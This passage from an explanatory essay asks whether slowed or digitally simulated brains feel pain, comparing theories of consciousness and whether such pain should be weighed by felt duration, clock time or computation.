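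Godfrey-Smith thinks time makes some difference to experience. He says that if the process behind an experience continues for one more millisecond, the experience has changed, even if the person can't tell. On this reasoning, a slowed pain would still be a pain, but it would differ from an ordinary one, perhaps by lasting longer.

Some theories go further and place consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025) describes Johnjoe McFadden's theory, in which neurons compute unconsciously and the field they generate carries out the conscious computation. In a uniformly slowed brain the voltages are the same, so the electric field would go through the same patterns at the same strength. The magnetic field depends on currents, which would be a hundred times weaker if the brain ran a hundred times slower. Under such a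 theory, the slowed brain could therefore be conscious or not, depending on which part of the field matters. A digital computer simulating neurons also produces electromagnetic fields, but their patterns come from its circuits and don't resemble the brain's.

One reply to all these arguments is that brain rhythms are themselves a kind of computation. According to the Picower Institute, the neuroscientist Earl Miller has proposed that travelling brain waves compute by adding together where they meet, and that consciousness emerges from them. *Computation & Consciousness* similarly replies to Seth and Godfrey-Smith that they use "computation" too narrowly. If this reply is right, a computational functionalist could still think that a digital simulation performs the wrong computation. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) describes a similar compromise, in which brains compute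 through a mix of continuous and discrete changes, with no clean division between software and hardware. None of these views implies that slow brains are less conscious than fast ones.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory makes the hardware matter in a different way. Seth traces the theory to a hypothesis Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. To apply it, one lists the parts of a physical system and the states each part can be in, sets the parts to every combination of states in turn, and works out how likely each combination is to come next. From these probabilities, one can calculate how much the system's present state determines about its past and future, and how much of that would be lost if one cut the connections between two groups of parts.

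The loss from the least damaging cut is the system's integrated information, written Φ (phi). If Φ is zero, the system is really several separate systems and has no experience of its own. Where two systems overlap, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious, according to the theory.

Φ depends on the interval over which it is calculated, which supporters call the time grain. Suppose two neurons copy each other's state every 5 milliseconds. Over 5 milliseconds, each takes on the state the other had, so cutting the connections would make their next states unpredictable. Over 1 millisecond, neither has had time to affect the other, and Φ is zero. Over 10 milliseconds, each returns to its original state, as if they had never interacted. The theory uses the interval that gives the highest Φ, which here is 5 milliseconds.

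A uniformly slowed brain passes this test easily. Whatever the normal brain does in a time τ, the slowed brain does in kτ, with the same probabilities, so

Φ of the slowed brain over kτ = Φ of the normal brain over τ

The highest value is therefore the same in both brains. For the two neurons slowed a hundredfold, it occurs at half a second instead of 5 milliseconds. Koch, who now supports the theory, puts the time scale relevant for consciousness at 5 to 500 milliseconds. In a brain slowed a hundredfold, that range would become half a second to 50 seconds. If the normal brain's interval were used for the slowed brain, its neurons would hardly have time to affect one another and its Φ would be close to zero. But clock time would then matter only because someone had chosen to fix the interval.

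A serial computer, by contrast, stores the voltage of each simulated neuron in a memory cell, and memory cells don't act on one another. Their values change only when the processor changes them, and all the data passes through a relatively small set of circuits. Very little is lost if the machine is divided in the right place, so supporters of integrated information theory say that it consists of many tiny systems, each with a small Φ. This is true whether the program simulates pain or the weather. A faster processor shortens the time interval at which Φ is highest but doesn't change that maximum.

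A slow copy with one chip per neuron falls between the two. If each chip acts directly on the others, as neurons do, the whole set might have a high Φ. But if each chip is an ordinary computer, the details of its circuits could lower the Φ of the whole set or make each chip a separate system. Finding out whether they do would take a calculation that nobody can do for a network the size of a brain.

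Critics of the theory object that it separates pain from everything a person does. A network with feedback can be replaced by a longer one in which signals only travel forwards. The new network gives the same responses for a limited time, but its Φ is zero. No experiment based on what people say or do could then show which network was in pain. Supporters can answer that they start from what experience is like, and that this result is what one should expect if experience isn't a matter of behaviour.

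The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, under integrated information theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a brain while doing nothing of interest. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. So anyone who turns to this theory because they find it absurd that a simulation worked out on paper could be conscious may have to accept a conscious grid of logic gates.

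### A minimum density of activity

The website that Vasco reposted from suggests that functionalists could rule out the clerk with pencil and paper by requiring a certain intensity of computation in space and time. At the middle estimate of 10^15 operations per second, a brain of 1.2 litres does about 8 × 10^14 operations per litre each second. The clerk's 300 billion sheets would take up about 2 billion litres, so at one operation every ten seconds she does 5 × 10^-11 operations per litre each second. The brain's computation is therefore about 10^25 times as intense as hers.

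A graphics chip, by contrast, can do 10^15 operations per second in much less than a litre, and it turns far more power into heat than the brain's 20 watts. If the reason for the requirement is thermodynamic, the case for consciousness is stronger for the chip than for a person. More activity also doesn't always mean more experience. During a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together, but the patient is unconscious.

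A brain slowed a hundredfold has a hundredth of the density, so a high enough threshold would exclude it. Its power would fall to 0.2 watts, but it would still use the same 20 joules to simulate the second after the stubbed toe. The two brains would therefore differ in power but not in energy used per biological second, and it is hard to see why a requirement should be based on power instead of energy.

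For the threshold to have a natural value, something relevant would have to keep its normal speed while the brain slowed down. Random molecular motion is a candidate. If a neuron's inputs arrived a hundred times more slowly but its membrane leaked charge at the usual rate, the inputs would leak away before they could add up, and the neuron would never fire. Warm tissue therefore has a minimum speed. But below that speed the brain stops going through the same states, so the limit doesn't show that a brain could go through those states too slowly to feel anything. Digital memory avoids the problem by holding its values for as long as necessary.

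Chris Percy, who leads the website, argues that computational theories of consciousness come under pressure to weaken one of three attractive claims (Percy, 2024): that the computation makes a causal difference, that the material doesn't matter, and that only some things are conscious. A density threshold would support the third claim by excluding the clerk and many other slow or scattered processes. But it would weaken the second, because a material that was too slow or too bulky could no longer support a mind.

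### Whether many things must happen at once

A person with a pain in the toe feels its location, its quality and a wish for it to stop all at once. Some people doubt that a processor could produce such an experience by computing one piece at a time, since at any moment most of the pieces are just numbers in storage. This objection has more intuitive force than the one about density, because serial execution clearly changes whether the pieces are computed together.

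But "at once" can't mean at exactly the same instant, even in a brain. Signals take milliseconds to travel between regions, so the activity behind a single feeling must be spread over some period. Suppose it must all fit within 50 milliseconds of clock time. A brain slowed a hundredfold would fail, because events that were 5 milliseconds apart would be half a second apart. A serial processor would pass if it could update every neuron many times within the 50 milliseconds, but nobody could build one that fast. At 10^15 operations per second, light travels only 0.3 micrometres during each operation, which leaves no time to fetch numbers from a memory large enough for a brain. Dennett made a similar point about serial machines in general, and concluded that real-time intelligence would need parallel hardware.

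If the period is instead measured in biological time, the serial simulation passes at any speed, because it completes all the updates for each simulated moment before starting the next.

The requirement can exclude serial machines while allowing slow brains if it concerns what the parts do rather than how fast they do it. Every neuron in a slowed brain is always doing something, such as letting ions through its membrane, whereas a neuron in a serial simulation does nothing between updates. Seth describes a similar proposal by Derek Shiller, who worries that functionalism makes it too easy to find minds. With enough freedom in deciding what counts as a part, one could find the organisation of a brain in the moving water of a bucket. Shiller would therefore require each part to play its role through its own causal powers. A memory cell doesn't obviously do this, because the processor performs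 the computation.

A functionalist can reply that the part consists of the memory cell and the processor, which it shares with all the other parts. This may be an acceptable way to divide a machine, but it is less natural than dividing a brain into neurons. Anyone who finds it too artificial has a reason to deny that a serial simulation feels pain, and making the processor a trillion times faster would not weaken that reason.

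### Replaying a recording

Some objections to slow simulation make it sound like a recording, in which one state follows another without causing it. A simulator could make such a recording by saving every spike in the second after the toe hits the door frame. With 86 billion neurons firing 0.3 times per second on average, there would be about 2.6 × 10^10 spikes. Seven bytes per spike are enough to record which neuron fired and when, so the file would be about 180 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary laptop. The laptop could then play back the spikes in the right order at any speed, but no replayed spike would cause another.

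During playback, no spike causes another. If someone deleted the spikes of a thousand neurons halfway through, the later spikes would appear unchanged, whereas in a simulation the deletion would change them. The file would also stay the same if the foot missed the door frame. Kanai and Ma exclude recordings for this reason, and so would a supporter of integrated information theory. The clerk differs from the laptop because different signals from the toe would lead her to calculate different numbers.

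The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain* (1981), imagined a man's neurons being kept in separate places, each with a device that stimulates it as its neighbours would have done. Every neuron is alive and fires when it would have in an intact brain, but none of them affects any other. If pain requires only the right neural activity, the man still feels it. Most functionalists would deny this, because the neurons no longer work together as a system.

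In 1989 another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, used a similar idea against functionalism. He imagined a simple machine that can only go through one fixed sequence of states, like a recording. He then added machinery that would take over if the input were different. The whole device gives the right response to every input, so it performs the full computation. But the added machinery does nothing when the expected input arrives, so if the whole device then feels pain and the simple machine doesn't, the difference must come from inactive parts.

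Maudlin's argument is a serious problem for the view that consciousness depends on computation. A functionalist can answer that idle parts often matter to what something is doing. A lifeguard who sits still all afternoon is guarding the swimmers because he would help if one were in trouble, which a cardboard cut-out in the same chair could not do. This answer is harder to accept for pain, which seems to happen at a particular time and shouldn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Slowing a simulation down doesn't affect the argument either way, since Maudlin's device could run at any speed.

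### How the theories compare

The table applies these views to three systems that each take 100 seconds to go through one biological second. The slowed brain is living tissue in which every process has slowed equally. The slow parallel copy has a digital chip for each neuron, with direct connections between the chips. The serial simulation runs on one processor. "Yes" means that the view gives no reason to deny that the system feels pain when its toe hits the door frame.

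| What pain requires | Slowed brain | Slow parallel copy | Serial simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right computation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of a body in time to protect it | Only if the body and its surroundings are slow too | Only if the body and its surroundings are slow too | Only if the body and its surroundings are slow too |
| A living system | Yes | No | No |
| Large-scale electrical rhythms | Yes, unless their frequency matters | Probably not | No |
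| The right electromagnetic field | Yes, if only the electric pattern matters | No | No |
| High integrated information | Yes | Depends on the circuits in each chip | No |
| A minimum density of activity in clock time | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Parts that are all active at once | Yes | Yes | No |

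## How to compare fast and slow pain morally

A theory can allow a slow simulation to feel pain without implying how much that pain counts. Suppose simulated brains feel pain at any speed, and one simulated person's toe hurts badly for ten minutes of her time. At a slowdown factor of 65, which the Digital Brain has reached, those ten minutes take 10 hours 50 minutes by the clock. At a thousand times the speed of a biological brain, they take 0.6 seconds. She has the same thoughts in both cases, and if asked afterwards, she would say her toe had hurt for about ten minutes.

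### Three ways to count ten minutes

Pain could count morally in proportion to its felt duration, its clock duration, or the amount of computation that went into it. The table applies these rules to the two simulations and an ordinary brain, using the middle estimate of 10^15 operations per biological second.

| Rule | Slow simulation | Ordinary brain | Fast simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt duration | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
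| Clock duration | 10 hours 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| Computation | 6 × 10^17 operations | 6 × 10^17 operations | 6 × 10^17 operations |

The brain's entry in the last row is the computation needed to simulate it, because the brain itself doesn't do arithmetic. The three pains are equally bad if we measure them by felt duration or by computation. If we measure them by clock duration, the slow one is 65 times as bad as the ordinary one and 65,000 times as bad as the fast one.

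In the online discussion *Sentience and clock speed*, Tomasik (2011) supports measuring pain by the amount of computation. If an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, he thinks those steps matter equally however quickly a machine runs them. He was agreeing with another participant, Pablo Stafforini, who had suggested that a faster computer produces the same amount of pain in less time.

Counting computation gives strange results when the programs differ. Suppose a second program simulates the same ten minutes but also tracks the chemistry inside cells, at 10^25 operations per biological second. Its pain would count ten billion times as much, even if the simulated person thought and said the same things. A programmer who found a more efficient method would make the pain less bad without changing anything the simulated person noticed. Tomasik avoids some of these results by counting only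 the processing that makes someone aware of her own emotions as good or bad, so that doubling the unconscious parts of a brain adds nothing. But this requires working out which operations those are. For one program running at different speeds, counting computation gives the same answer as felt duration, so the main disagreement is between felt and clock duration.

### Why felt duration seems to matter

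Tomasik quotes a passage from "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They imagine a simulated person who runs a thousand times faster than a brain and watches the world through a camera. If somebody drops a coffee mug, she can finish the morning paper and send a few emails while it falls. One second on the clock is 17 minutes of what they call subjective time for her.

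Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish this from misjudging the time. A stimulant might make someone's thoughts race, but it probably doesn't much change the speed of the brain's basic processes. They then ask how to measure a four-year prison sentence if the simulated person commits a crime. Four years by the clock would be 4,000 years for her, while four of her own years would take about a day and a half.

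Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2021) rely on the same intuition, according to Mogensen, when they argue that digital minds could one day account for most of the wellbeing in the world. Speed is one of several reasons they give. Electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than neurons. At a million times the speed of a brain, an 80-year life would take 42 minutes. If clock time were the right measure, a simulated person who spent that whole life in agony would have suffered no more than someone in equally intense pain for 42 minutes.

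This is very hard to believe from her point of view. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted on a web forum, makes the point with an arcade game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. If someone lifted a headset off them and they remembered that their whole life so far had been a game lasting a few minutes, most people would not conclude that their life had contained only a few minutes' worth of love and pain. The thesis compares this with an equally short game that implants false memories of a long life at the start. The player would believe the same things on waking, but would have lived through very little. The fast simulation is like the first game, because it goes through every stage of the ten minutes. A simulation that began half a second before the end, with false memories of a sore toe, would be like the second.

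Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) also argues briefly for the same conclusion. It assumes that if two experiences are exactly alike for the people who have them, they are equally good or bad in themselves. It follows that ten minutes of pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast are no worse than five minutes at the normal rate.

The blog also discusses an argument for comparing pains by clock time, though the argument doesn't show why clock minutes are the right unit. One can describe a ten-minute pain as ten one-minute pains, and more pain is worse than less. By that reasoning, the slow simulation has 650 one-minute pains and the ordinary brain has only ten. But one can just as easily divide the slow pain into minutes of biological time, which also gives ten.

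Jason Schukraft, who studied time experience in animals for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that felt duration matters morally for the same reason felt intensity does. If two people receive the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, her pain is worse, and he sees no reason to treat duration differently. Mogensen replies in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* that this comparison doesn't support felt duration. The strength of the shock corresponds to how long the shock lasts, and the strength of the pain to how long the pain lasts. We should care about the pain in both cases, but we can still time it with a clock. This seems right, so the case for felt duration has to rest on the examples of fast and slow lives.

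### What felt duration could be

Mogensen argues that these examples rely on felt duration, a notion nobody understands very well. Felt duration can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone whose pain lasts six minutes is no better off for believing that it lasted five. A difference in felt duration has to involve some difference in the experience itself. Most experiments on time perception only test people's beliefs. When researchers also ask how fast time seemed to pass, people's answers are unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute.

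He considers two theories of what the feeling is. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips developed one of them to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. According to this theory, people are aware of outside events alongside their own thoughts, so when their thoughts speed up, events seem slow.

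Mogensen finds this plausible but doesn't see why it would make a pain worse. He thinks a sore toe is no worse merely because thoughts pass more quickly while it hurts. Faster thinking might allow more dread, but then the pain would be worse because it was more intense. He adds that there may be no natural unit for an amount of thought. Comparing amounts of thought in very different minds could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

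Neither point settles the case of the ten minutes. The same brain has the same thoughts at both speeds, so we can tell that the amounts are equal without a unit. Mogensen asks whether faster thoughts make a pain worse when the pain itself is unchanged, but in the fast simulation, whatever produces the pain speeds up too. *The Subject in Subjective Time* makes a related objection. When people imagine thinking faster, they picture a racing mind, which doesn't seem to matter much. If all their mental processes sped up, including perception, the world would seem to move in slow motion.

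The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends the other theory, in which experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer the more frames it takes up. There is some evidence for frames in vision. People looking at a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. In another experiment, volunteers watched a stream of lines in which small sideways shifts in opposite directions could cancel each other out. A shift at the start cancelled one at 330 milliseconds, but the one at 330 did not cancel another at 490, although those two were closer together. This suggests that the brain processes visual information in blocks of about 450 milliseconds.

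If pain came in blocks of that length, the ten minutes would contain about 1,300 of them at any speed. Each would take 29 seconds in the slow simulation and less than half a millisecond in the fast one. One could compare the pains by counting blocks, but Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible. Such a mind would have no blocks, infinitely many, or one for each unbroken period of consciousness. In the last case, counting blocks would make eight hours of its pain no worse than one second.

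So he looks for a reason why dividing a pain into more frames would make it worse. One possibility is that more frames capture more detail. Suppose badness rises with the square of intensity, and a pain has an intensity of 8 for one moment and 2 for the next. For someone who feels the two moments separately, the total badness is 64 + 4 = 68. Someone whose single, longer frame averages them feels an intensity of 5 throughout, so the total is 25 + 25 = 50. But the extra detail wouldn't make a perfectly steady pain worse. It also wouldn't make one simulation's pain worse than the other's, because both reproduce the same detail.

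The other possibility is that people are briefly unconscious between frames. If each frame of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, then packing the frames together until no gaps remain can increase the time spent in pain by a factor of at most

1 + y/x

If frames last 10 milliseconds and gaps last 90, the pain can become at most 10 times worse in this way. To become a thousand times worse, it would have to fill no more than a thousandth of an ordinary person's waking life. This account also measures pain in clock time, since more frames are worse only because they fill more of it. And it assumes that the frames keep their length when time seems to slow down, whereas a simulation that speeds everything up shortens both the frames and the gaps.

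Michael St. Jules has pointed out an exception. If each frame were instantaneous, there would be no durations to add up, so the natural measure would be the number of frames, and the fast and slow pains would be equally bad. Nobody knows how to test whether frames are instantaneous.

### Replaying a life at another speed

Mogensen also discusses the intuition that replaying a life faster loses nothing. He imagines tiny probes that record everything in a woman's nervous system from birth to death. After her death, computers use the records to simulate her life, some in less than an hour and others over decades. Every simulated woman has the same experiences, and none can tell how fast she is running, so it seems the speed can't affect how good or bad her life feels overall.

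He replies with the example of a much simpler mind, which feels one steady pain and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. In one case it exists for one second, and in another for two. Every moment t of the shorter pain can be paired with the moment 2t of the longer one, and the mind could not tell the paired moments apart because they are exactly alike. But the two-second pain is surely worse. So two pains need not be equally bad, even if someone can't tell them apart in this way.

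The example refutes that general principle, but it doesn't support measuring pain by clock time. If the mind runs at its normal speed both times, the two-second pain also contains twice as much biological time and twice as much computation, and either could explain why it is worse. To support clock time, the example would have to compare one second of the mind's activity with the same activity run at half speed, so that it takes two seconds. It is much less obvious that the slower pain would be worse.

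A second reason to think speed is irrelevant is that the computation is the same at any speed, and the mathematical model of a computation doesn't include how long its steps take. Mogensen answers that a model can leave out something important. Experience takes place in time, and scientists who treat the mind as a computation add assumptions about timing when they want to match a real brain. The model's omission of timing is therefore a poor reason to think that clock time has no moral importance.

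The reader who compared two identical brains, one running twice as fast as the other, replied without relying on computation that any plausible theory of consciousness and moral value should count the pain in both equally. Mogensen answered that the same objection applies to any description of a mind that omits how long each stage lasts. He acknowledged that he hadn't argued that the two pains differ in badness, only that one reason for thinking them equal was a bad one. When the reader asked what such a description fails to explain about consciousness, Mogensen mentioned only that experience unfolds in time. That is true of both brains, so it doesn't show that the slower one suffers more.

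The same critic noted that speed may matter less for other parts of a good life. If two people want the same kind of marriage and career, and both get them over the same forty years, it isn't clear that the one who thinks twice as fast has gained twice as much.

Anyone who compares pains by clock time has to decide which parts of that time to count. A comment on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* points out that lowering a processor's clock speed makes it wait longer between steps but doesn't slow the signals inside it. If the simulated person feels nothing during the waits, the slow pain lasts much less than 10 hours 50 minutes. The Digital Brain's chips could in theory do the arithmetic for ten biological minutes in about 14 seconds, and the rest of the time is spent fetching data, sending messages and waiting. Measured by clock time, the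 slow pain could be far worse than the ordinary one or far less bad, depending on which of these count.

Vasco Grilo proposed a mixed rule in the same discussion. He treats an experience as a series of separate states and adds up their pain. In his example, a machine at half speed holds each state for twice as long, so the total doubles. A machine at double speed merges neighbouring states, but each merged state keeps the pain of both, so the total doesn't change. By this rule, the slow simulation's ten minutes would be 65 times as bad as ten ordinary minutes, while the fast simulation's would be as bad as the ordinary ones. It's unclear why merging two states should preserve their combined pain when holding one state for twice as long doubles its pain.

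### Adding up pain by subject

*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to justify felt duration by asking what we are adding up. On what the thesis calls the container view, wellbeing is valuable in itself and people are the places where it occurs, like buckets that hold water. It is then natural to measure the pain at each moment of clock time and add up the results. If E(t) is the intensity of the pain at clock time t, the total is

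∫ E(t) dt

On the subject view, pain is bad because it is bad for somebody. The thesis suggests that we should then add up how much of the person's mental life the pain affects. If T(t) is how far her mental processes have got by clock time t, and T′(t) is their speed, the total becomes

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

For a steady pain of intensity E, this gives the same result for both simulations:

slow: E × 39,000 seconds × 1/65 = 600E

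fast: E × 0.6 seconds × 1,000 = 600E

The first formula gives 39,000E and 0.6E.

To show that the second formula is reasonable, the thesis compares experience with water flowing through a pipe. To find how much water has passed, you multiply the time by the speed of the flow. Similarly, if a brain runs half as fast for twice as long, the same number of neurons fire. Adding up the number of neurons firing at each instant would give twice the total it gives at the original speed, but only because each firing lasts twice as long.

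When presented with the thesis's proposal, Mogensen objected that people may be their feelings rather than their thoughts. If pain matters only because of how it feels, it's unclear why the speed of the accompanying thoughts should change how much it matters. The thesis answers that we have no better reason to measure feelings moment by moment than to measure neurons firing that way. But it acknowledges that an unchanging feeling remains a difficult case, because nothing in it seems to flow.

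The formula also depends on the choice of T. If T is progress through biological time, the two simulations come out equal because both go through ten biological minutes. The comparison with water makes this a natural choice, but someone who thinks pain accumulates by the clock could set T equal to clock time and get the first formula back. The author admits that the argument is incomplete and that part of its appeal is an intuition too strong to give up. The author's example is refusing to swap one second of agony for half a second in which the same agony felt as if it lasted a million years.

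### Measuring felt duration in animals

Even if felt duration is the right measure, it is hard to tell how long a pain feels to another creature. Researchers have looked for clues in critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. It is about 60 flickers per second for people, 146 for a small bird, the pied flycatcher, and 15 for the leatherback turtle. If felt duration rose in proportion to this rate, ten minutes of pain would feel like 24 minutes to the flycatcher and two and a half minutes to the turtle.

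Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* reports thresholds for more than 70 species, ranging from about 7 to 200 flickers per second. Species that seem similar sometimes have very different thresholds. Schukraft, who wrote the report, thinks there is only about a 40 per cent chance that the thresholds roughly track felt duration, even under ideal conditions. Evolution could have given a bird the fast vision it needs to catch insects in flight without making its pains feel longer.

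In a thesis on how quickly people and animals can see changes, Haarlem found that thresholds also vary substantially between healthy people, though each person's stays stable over time. If these thresholds measured how long experiences feel, the same ten minutes of pain would be consistently worse for some people than for others. That is possible, but a vision test alone isn't enough to show it.

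Evidence from frightening events also suggests that felt duration can change without a change in the speed of vision. Mogensen cites an experiment in which people in a frightening free fall showed no improvement in how finely they could see changes over time. It isn't certain that time feels slower during such events. Rethink Priorities mentions a survey in which only 15 of 28 fighter pilots who had ejected from their aircraft reported that time slowed down. Some researchers think that fear leaves unusually detailed memories, so people later conclude that the event lasted longer than it did.

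Other measures give different results. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest, but some fast reactions are reflexes that may involve no experience. Tomasik quotes theoretical estimates that a mouse's neurons fire 3.7 times as often as a person's on average, but he doubts that firing rates track the speed of experience. Schukraft wrote that only a handful of studies had tried to test felt duration directly in people, and none had in other animals.

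The two simulations are much easier to compare, because they are copies of the same brain and the programmers know their speeds. The fast simulation could see flicker in a light flashing up to 60,000 times per second, while a lamp flashing once a second would look steady to the slow one. Both effects follow from the slowdown factor. There is no such factor for a flycatcher, or for a digital mind that nobody modelled on a brain, because neither has a faster copy of a human brain.

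Despite these problems, Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences between species at about 70 per cent. He estimated that songbirds and honeybees might have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as people. Mogensen puts the chance at 10 to 30 per cent. He is less convinced than Schukraft that the differences matter morally, though he doesn't think they are less likely to exist.

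Someone unsure whether to count felt duration or clock duration could try averaging the two rules, but the result depends on which pain is the fixed unit. Suppose they give the rules equal credence. If the ordinary ten-minute pain counts as 1 under both, the slow pain counts as 33 and the fast one as about a half. If the fast pain counts as 1 under both instead, the ordinary pain counts as about 500, so the fast one is worth only about 1/500 of it. The same difficulty arises in weighing atoms against people. An ordinary brain may seem the natural unit because everyone is familiar with its pain, but neither rule requires that choice.

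### Total badness and urgency

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether it is more urgent to help a fast mind in pain than a human. Urgency is a separate question from how bad the pain is in total. Suppose both simulated people will stay in pain until somebody stops it. Each minute of delay then adds 1,000 felt minutes of pain, or nearly 17 hours, for the fast one and less than a second for the slow one.

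If felt duration counts, a technician who needs five minutes to fix each simulation should therefore start with the fast one. The slow one will suffer for an extra 4.6 felt seconds while it waits, whereas the fast one would suffer for an extra three and a half felt days if she fixed it second. If clock duration counts instead, the order doesn't matter, because whichever simulation waits will suffer for an extra five minutes.

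But if the pain will stop by itself after ten felt minutes, the technician should go to the slow simulation first, even though the person in the fast one is suffering at a much higher rate. In the fast simulation, the pain will be over in 0.6 seconds. Even if she had a finger on the switch and reacted in 0.35 seconds, as people do to a painful laser pulse, she would prevent only the last four felt minutes. If she took an hour to reach the slow simulation, the person in it would have been in pain for only 55 felt seconds, and she could still prevent the other nine minutes.

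Fast simulations therefore need safeguards in place before they start, such as a program that stops the simulation when it detects signs of distress. Programmers could also run a new simulation slowly at first to give themselves time to notice problems. Running it slowly doesn't make any pain worse if felt duration is the right measure. But if clock duration is the right measure, a slowdown factor of 65 makes each felt minute of pain 65 times as bad, although the programmers may catch the problem after fewer felt minutes.

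The rules disagree most sharply if the technician can't stop the simulation but can change its speed. If clock duration is what matters, she should run the remaining pain as fast as possible, which would make the slow person's ten minutes 65,000 times less bad if she did it at the start. If felt duration is what matters, speeding up the simulation wouldn't make the pain any less bad, and it would leave no time for anyone to find a way to stop it. If she can pause the program, she can delay choosing between the rules, as long as the simulated person feels nothing during the pause.
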